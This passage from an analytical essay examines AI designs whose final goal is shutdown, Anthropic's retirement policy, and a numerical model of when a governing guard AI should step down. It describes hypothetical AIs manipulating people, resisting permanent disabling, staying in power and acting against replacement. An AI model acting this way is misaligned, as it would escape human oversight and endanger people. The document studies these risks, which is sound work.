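Goldstein and Robinson would avoid the need for indifference by making shutdown the AI's only final goal. Its makers might then, for example, lock the off button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open it once the AI had done some useful work. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, and would have no reason to attack anyone.

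They also expect this goal to cause less trouble than most others, because an AI that has shut down can't keep acting. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain it has succeeded, so it may keep recounting them and making spares.

Conitzer suggests placing the AI inside two barriers, with a shutdown button between them. The makers would design the inner barrier so that any AI with a worrying ability could get through it. The outer barrier would be as strong as they could make it. An AI too weak to reach the button would work on a secondary goal, such as being helpful. Conitzer lists four conditions that would make the plan succeed:

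- Every dangerous ability comes with a slightly weaker version that is enough to reach the button.
- The makers try out an AI with that weaker version before they build a dangerous one.
- That AI presses the button at once.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

He calls these assumptions strong, and offers the plan only as an addition to other safety methods.

Neither proposal could have produced the AI in the example country, because an AI that wanted to be off and was powerful enough to govern would have shut down on its first day. The idea is more relevant to the end of the AI's rule, when it might adopt shutdown as its goal to avoid being tempted to stay. The objections then concern what it would do while shutting itself down.

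Some objections concern harm to bystanders. An AI that wanted to be switched off might frighten or manipulate people into doing it if they were slow to act. Goldstein and Robinson reply that its makers could shut it down very slowly if it behaved badly, so that cooperating would get it switched off sooner. That reply assumes that the makers control the AI's computers, which people in the example country do not. But an AI with decisive power could switch itself off, so it would have little need to manipulate anyone.

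The AI might give more weight to whether it would stay off. Conitzer notes that it could rearrange the world to make its shutdown plan more reliable, or launch other powerful AIs to confirm that the plan had worked. Yudkowsky's *Shutdown problem* (2016) therefore makes the absence of a hidden copy part of the goal itself. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI that regarded every copy of itself as part of itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none survived.

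The AI might also come to value the process of leaving more than leaving itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI whose real goal is to shut down. Because steps towards shutdown serve that goal, a flawed training process might teach the AI to value the steps themselves. It would then have a reason to stay on and keep taking them. In the example country, such an AI could spend a century training epidemiologists, destroying override codes and holding farewell ceremonies without ever leaving.

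A dormant guard raises a different problem, because its shutdown is meant to be temporary. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI whose goal is temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently. They think an AI whose goal is permanent shutdown has less reason to do this. In this respect, an AI that dismantles itself may be easier to design than one that sleeps safely.

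People could undo the arrangement. Conitzer asks whether they would turn the AI back on and make shutdown harder the next time. He also worries about people becoming dependent on an AI that eventually manages to shut itself down. The five-year handover in the example country addresses part of that danger, since engineers and doctors can take over before the AI leaves. But if the first winter without it went badly, many people would want it back and would be strongly tempted to restart any surviving copy.

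### What Anthropic asks of its models and does with retired ones

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company hopes to give its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to use power with restraint, refuse power it should not have, and cooperate with the people who oversee that power and may take it back. Claude may object to being shut down or retrained, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that people could not later revoke.

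The constitution records what Anthropic wants, and training may not fully achieve it. The constitution also covers an easier case, because Anthropic can take power away from Claude today, so Claude mainly has to refrain from resisting. An AI with decisive power would have to give up that power itself, because nobody could take it away.

Anthropic's policy on retired models is closer to dormancy than to dismantling, because the company could run a retired Claude again from its stored weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because earlier models had sometimes behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and partly because it was uncertain whether models have interests that matter morally.

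Storing retired models seems sensible when a company can control them, and it may give them less reason to resist retirement. A departing AI might likewise leave more willingly if it expected people to store it and perhaps revive it later. But dismantling is meant to leave no such copy, and whoever held one could revive the AI as a ruler.

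## When the protection is worth its own risk

Inspectors can reduce the danger from a guard but cannot rule it out, so whether to keep one depends on how that danger compares with the dangers the guard prevents. A small model helps compare them. It counts only unrecoverable catastrophes, and all its numbers are illustrative.

### A model with four numbers

Let *h* be the annual hazard without a backstop. If *h* is 0.2 per cent, a society has a 99.8 per cent chance of getting through each year and about an 82 per cent chance of getting through a hundred years.

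Let *q* be the share of catastrophes that the backstop prevents. The hazard then falls to *h*(1 − *q*), which is 0.04 per cent if *q* is 0.8.

People who expect the guard to rescue them may become careless, as insured banks seem to. Let *d* be the factor by which this carelessness multiplies the hazard. If *d* is 1.5, people start 50 per cent more catastrophes, and the hazard that the guard fails to stop is *hd*(1 − *q*), or 0.06 per cent.

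The guard might also cause an unrecoverable catastrophe itself. Its values might drift, a faction might capture it, or it might respond to a false alarm with something irreversible. Let *m* be the annual chance of this. The total hazard with a guard is then *hd*(1 − *q*) + *m*, and the guard improves survival only if this is less than *h*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*m* < *h* × (1 − *d*(1 − *q*))

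With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.14 per cent a year, so a guard is worth having if it would cause a catastrophe less than about once in 700 years on average.

| Arrangement | Annual hazard | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 0.20% | 82% |
| Backstop with *m* = 0.05% | 0.11% | 90% |
| Backstop with *m* = 0.2% | 0.26% | 77% |

The guard in the last row stops four out of five catastrophes but leaves people worse off than they would be with no guard.

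The same arithmetic can compare two guards. Suppose a discretionary guard stops nine catastrophes in ten but has an *m* of 0.1 per cent, while a bound guard stops six in ten and has an *m* of 0.02 per cent. The total hazard is 0.13 per cent a year with the discretionary guard and 0.14 per cent with the bound one, so the extra protection from discretion only slightly outweighs the extra danger.

### When the guard should leave

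People may become more competent after the AI stops governing. Suppose this makes *h* fall by 3 per cent of its value each year, so that it drops from 0.2 per cent to about 0.07 per cent after 34 years. The guard then has fewer catastrophes to stop, but is as dangerous as ever. With *m* at 0.05 per cent, it should retire after *t* years, when the two sides of the condition are equal:

0.14% × 0.97*ᵗ* = 0.05%, so *t* = ln(0.14 ÷ 0.05) ÷ −ln(0.97) ≈ 34

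The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Retire after |
|---|---|
| None | 34 years |
| *h* starts at 0.4% | 57 years |
| *h* starts at 0.1% | 11 years |
| *m* is 0.02% | 64 years |
| *m* is 0.1% | 11 years |
| *q* is 0.9 | 40 years |
| *q* is 0.5 | At once |
| *d* is 1, so nobody becomes careless | 38 years |
| *d* is 3 | 15 years |
| *h* falls by 1% a year | 102 years |
| *h* falls by 5% a year | 20 years |

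The date depends heavily on how fast people improve and how dangerous the guard is. Making an already good guard better at stopping catastrophes changes it much less.

If people don't improve, the date never comes, and the hazard could even rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. In one version, the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth raises it by about the same amount every year. The case for a guard would get stronger with time there.

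If the hazard does fall, a guard that stays too long can cancel its benefit. With the original inputs and *h* falling by 3 per cent a year, people have a 93.8 per cent chance of surviving the century without a guard. This rises to 95.1 per cent if a guard leaves after 34 years. By about year 87, a guard that stays has added as much risk as it has removed, and if it stays for the whole century, the chance of survival is 93.3 per cent.

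Leaving ten years too early or too late would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the total risk, so the exact date matters little. An AI that asks each year whether leaving now might lead to extinction should remember that, near the right date, staying is about as dangerous as leaving.

A hazard that falls over time also favours changing the type of guard. In the earlier comparison, the discretionary guard is slightly better than the bound one at first, but worse after about four years. The bound guard should then retire after about 45 years. On these numbers, it would be better for a guard to start with discretion, then accept limits and finally dismantle itself, provided that people could still impose the limits after letting it keep its discretion.

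### Putting a price on lost freedom

So far we have counted a year under a guard as worth as much as a year without one. A republican would disagree, because people under a guard live under a power they do not control. Let *c* be the fraction of each year's value that they lose as a result. A year under a guard is then worth 1 − *c* times as much as a year without one.

With a constant hazard *h* and no time limit, a society can expect to last 1/*h* years. That is 500 years without a guard, and about 909 years with one whose *m* is 0.05 per cent. Keeping the guard forever is better if 909 × (1 − *c*) is more than 500, so *c*, the share of life's value lost to the guard, has to be below about 45 per cent.

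That result depends on caring about the distant future as much as the present. If people count only the next hundred years, they can expect about 91 years without the guard and 95 with it, so the guard is worth having only if *c* is below about 4 per cent. Most of its benefit goes to people who would be born much later. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar calculation to assess whether pausing science for a year would be worthwhile if new technology brings a yearly chance of extinction. It multiplies that chance by the value of the whole future that extinction would prevent. If that future is valuable enough, a small reduction in the risk outweighs almost anything people could lose in the meantime.

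Some philosophers would refuse to put a number on *c*. Beaumont, in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination*, writes that accepting less liberty in return for security would be "anathema" to Pettit. If freedom is a status, a person is either free or dominated. Goldwater contrasts this view with that of critics such as Carter and Kramer, for whom unfreedom depends on how likely interference is. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, but people living under a guard with decisive power would fail his eyeball test. On this view they would be unfree, as even a well-treated slave is, so a year under the guard couldn't count as 80 per cent of a free year.

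This is a strong objection to a permanent guard, but it may not rule out a temporary one. Suppose only the years without a guard have value. If the hazard falls by 3 per cent a year and the guard leaves after 34 years, people lose about 33 expected years of freedom, but their chance of surviving those 34 years rises from 95.8 to 97.1 per cent. The guard would be worthwhile if a free society that got that far could then expect to last more than about 2,600 years, which it might well do if the hazard kept falling.

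A republican could still reject this trade, because the people who lose their freedom are not the ones who gain. A parliament may have no right to make its own citizens unfree so that later generations are more likely to exist. The trade also fails completely if the AI doesn't eventually give up its emergency power.

### How high is the hazard?

Natural dangers alone would hardly ever justify a guard. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that their chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. With the model's other numbers unchanged, *m* would then have to be below about 1 in 1.2 million for a guard to be justified. The paper also reports the caution that modern societies may be more fragile than that record suggests. But most of the case for a guard rests on dangers that people create,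 and we have no long record of those.

Researchers have asked people to guess instead. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts on catastrophic risks competed with "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting shorter-term events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares them with the philosopher Toby Ord's much higher estimate. Ord's figure is closer to what *h* measures because it covers existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

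The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts that May and June. It asked about any catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Humanity might recover from many such catastrophes, so the estimate probably overstates *h*, although it leaves out a permanent tyranny that kills few people.

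The table spreads each estimate evenly over the years to 2100, then gives the largest *m* at which a guard would still be worth having if *q* is 0.8 and *d* is 1.5.

| Estimate | Chance by 2100 | Per year | Largest acceptable *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 1% | 0.013% | 0.009% |
| Tournament experts, extinction | 6% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 16% | about 0.2% | about 0.14% |
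| 2026 panel if AI advances fast, a tenth of humanity killed | 15% | 0.22% | 0.15% |

A guard with an *m* of 0.05 per cent would do more harm than good if the superforecasters are right. It would be worth keeping for about three years if the tournament's experts are right, and for decades if Ord is right.

Surveys of AI researchers are harder to use. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 per cent,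 apparently from the same survey, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

The survey question also had no time limit. A 10 per cent risk spread over 50 years is about 0.2 per cent a year, which could justify a guard with an *m* of 0.05 per cent. Spread over 500 years, the same risk is about 0.02 per cent a year, which would not justify that guard.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before a talk on the subject, gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent. These people had chosen to attend the talk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers who had given 5 per cent.

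AI models agree with one another much more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the researchers' question, and the middle 90 per cent of their estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. That agreement is weak evidence that 10 per cent is right, because the models learned from much of the same writing and may be repeating it.

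Even a perfect estimate of today's risk would need adjusting for the example country. The median expert on the 2026 panel attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in a scenario where AI advances fast. The example country has already built a powerful AI and survived it, so it may no longer face part of that risk. *h* might be nearer 0.07 per cent than 0.22 if nobody could build a rival AI, but it could be much higher if rivals were easy to build.

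The panel's answers slightly support the idea that the hazard will fall. In the fast scenario, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. Read as a single forecast, these figures imply a hazard of about 0.2 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. The hazard would then be falling by closer to 2 per cent a year than 3, which would move the guard's retirement from year 34 to about year 56. But these are medians of separate answers, and nobody asked the experts how quickly a society would learn after an AI stopped governing it.

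### Why nobody can measure *q* or *m*

The estimates of *h* are poor, and there are no data for *q* or *m*. To measure *q*, someone would have to watch a guard face many potential catastrophes and count how many it stopped. Nobody has built such a guard, and if one failed against an extinction threat, nobody would be left to record the failure. Drills would test a guard only against dangers that somebody had imagined.

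The AI's thirty years in office are very weak evidence about *m*, because going that long without causing a disaster rules out only a yearly risk above about 10 per cent. The record also comes from an AI that was governing, and one that stands idle for decades could go wrong in other ways.

The closest real case may be a debate about asteroids. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) asked whether people should build rockets and nuclear explosives to push a dangerous asteroid off course. They put the chance of an impact that would disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand over the next century. But anyone with this technology could also push an asteroid towards the Earth. Astronomers then knew of about a hundred large asteroids, and one of those that an attacker could use would come close enough only about once a century. If astronomers catalogued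 all of the roughly 2,000 they expected to exist, an attacker might need to wait only a few years.

Sagan and Ostro had an estimate of the risk from asteroid impacts, but none of the risk that technology for deflecting asteroids would be misused. They could say only that misuse had "unknown but probably much higher annual probabilities". Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disputes that judgement, and neither side has a record of past misuse that could settle the question.

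They advised building telescopes but waiting to build the rockets until someone found an asteroid on course for the Earth, which would probably give decades of warning. Telescopes alone have since dealt with much of the problem. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that astronomers have tracked 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and that the estimated chance of such an impact in the coming century is now about 1 in 120,000. A departing AI could sometimes help in the same way, by improving people's ability to detect a danger without leaving them a weapon against it. But an engineered virus might give only days of warning, far too little time to build a defence.

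### Waiting because dismantling is final

If nobody knows *q* or *m*, keeping the guard for now can seem cautious, because dismantling it is the only step people can't undo.

Economists have a precise version of this argument, called "quasi-option value". The OECD describes it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. The idea goes back to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and, separately, by Henry. It applies only when people can't reverse the decision, the result is uncertain, and they could learn more by waiting.

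An example shows how much waiting can be worth. Suppose *h* stays at 0.2 per cent, *q* is 0.8 and *d* is 1.5. People think the guard is equally likely to be safe, with an *m* of 0.02 per cent, or dangerous, with an *m* of 0.3 per cent. The average is 0.16 per cent, just above the threshold of 0.14, so if they had to decide today they should dismantle it. But they could study it for ten years first. The table adds up the yearly risks over sixty years.

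| Choice | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Dismantle the guard now | 12% |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then dismantle it | 12.2% |
| Wait ten years, learn which kind it is, and keep it only if it is safe | 9.2% |
| Wait and learn the same, but a dangerous guard refuses to go | 13.2% |

Waiting is clearly best if people can learn which kind of guard they have and then act on what they learn. Both conditions are doubtful. Inspectors might not understand the guard any better after ten years of good behaviour. A guard whose values were drifting might accept being dismantled today but refuse in ten years, so people could lose the option to dismantle it while they were studying it.

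A catastrophe while the AI is on standby is as irreversible as dismantling its emergency power. The OECD's account allows for irreversible effects on both sides of a decision. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, adds that the value of what people learn by preserving something differs from the net value of preserving it. Even when there is plenty to learn, people have to subtract what they lose by waiting.

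How fast that danger grows depends on the type of risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models the development of more capable AI, separates "state risk", which builds up for as long as a situation lasts, from "step risk", which comes with each advance. Keeping a guard carries a state risk, since *m* applies every year. Dismantling it carries a step risk, since the AI or the engineers might make a fatal mistake in the process. Waiting adds to the state risk every year, and it reduces the step risk only if people use the time to make dismantling safer.

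A guard willing to be removed might also stay because nobody gets round to it, much as governments kept postponing the destruction of the smallpox stocks. Sagan and Ostro saw how fear and institutional interests could produce the same result. They expected a full survey of asteroids to reveal thousands of near misses before it found one real threat, and worried that a frightened public would demand protection from dangers that did not exist. They also noted that nuclear defences appealed to parts of a defence establishment whose budgets were shrinking. In the example country, the engineers who maintained the guard would have jobs to protect. Its sensors would report suspicious outbreaks every year, and even the harmless ones could become reasons to delay removing it.

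Dependence can make waiting look right even to people who do the calculation honestly. The retirement date of 34 years assumes that people become careful again as soon as the guard leaves. If they stay careless, they face a hazard of *hd* instead of *h* after it leaves, and they should keep it until about year 51. If carelessness also grew by about 3 per cent a year while the guard was there, that growth would cancel the whole improvement in the hazard, and there would be no retirement date.
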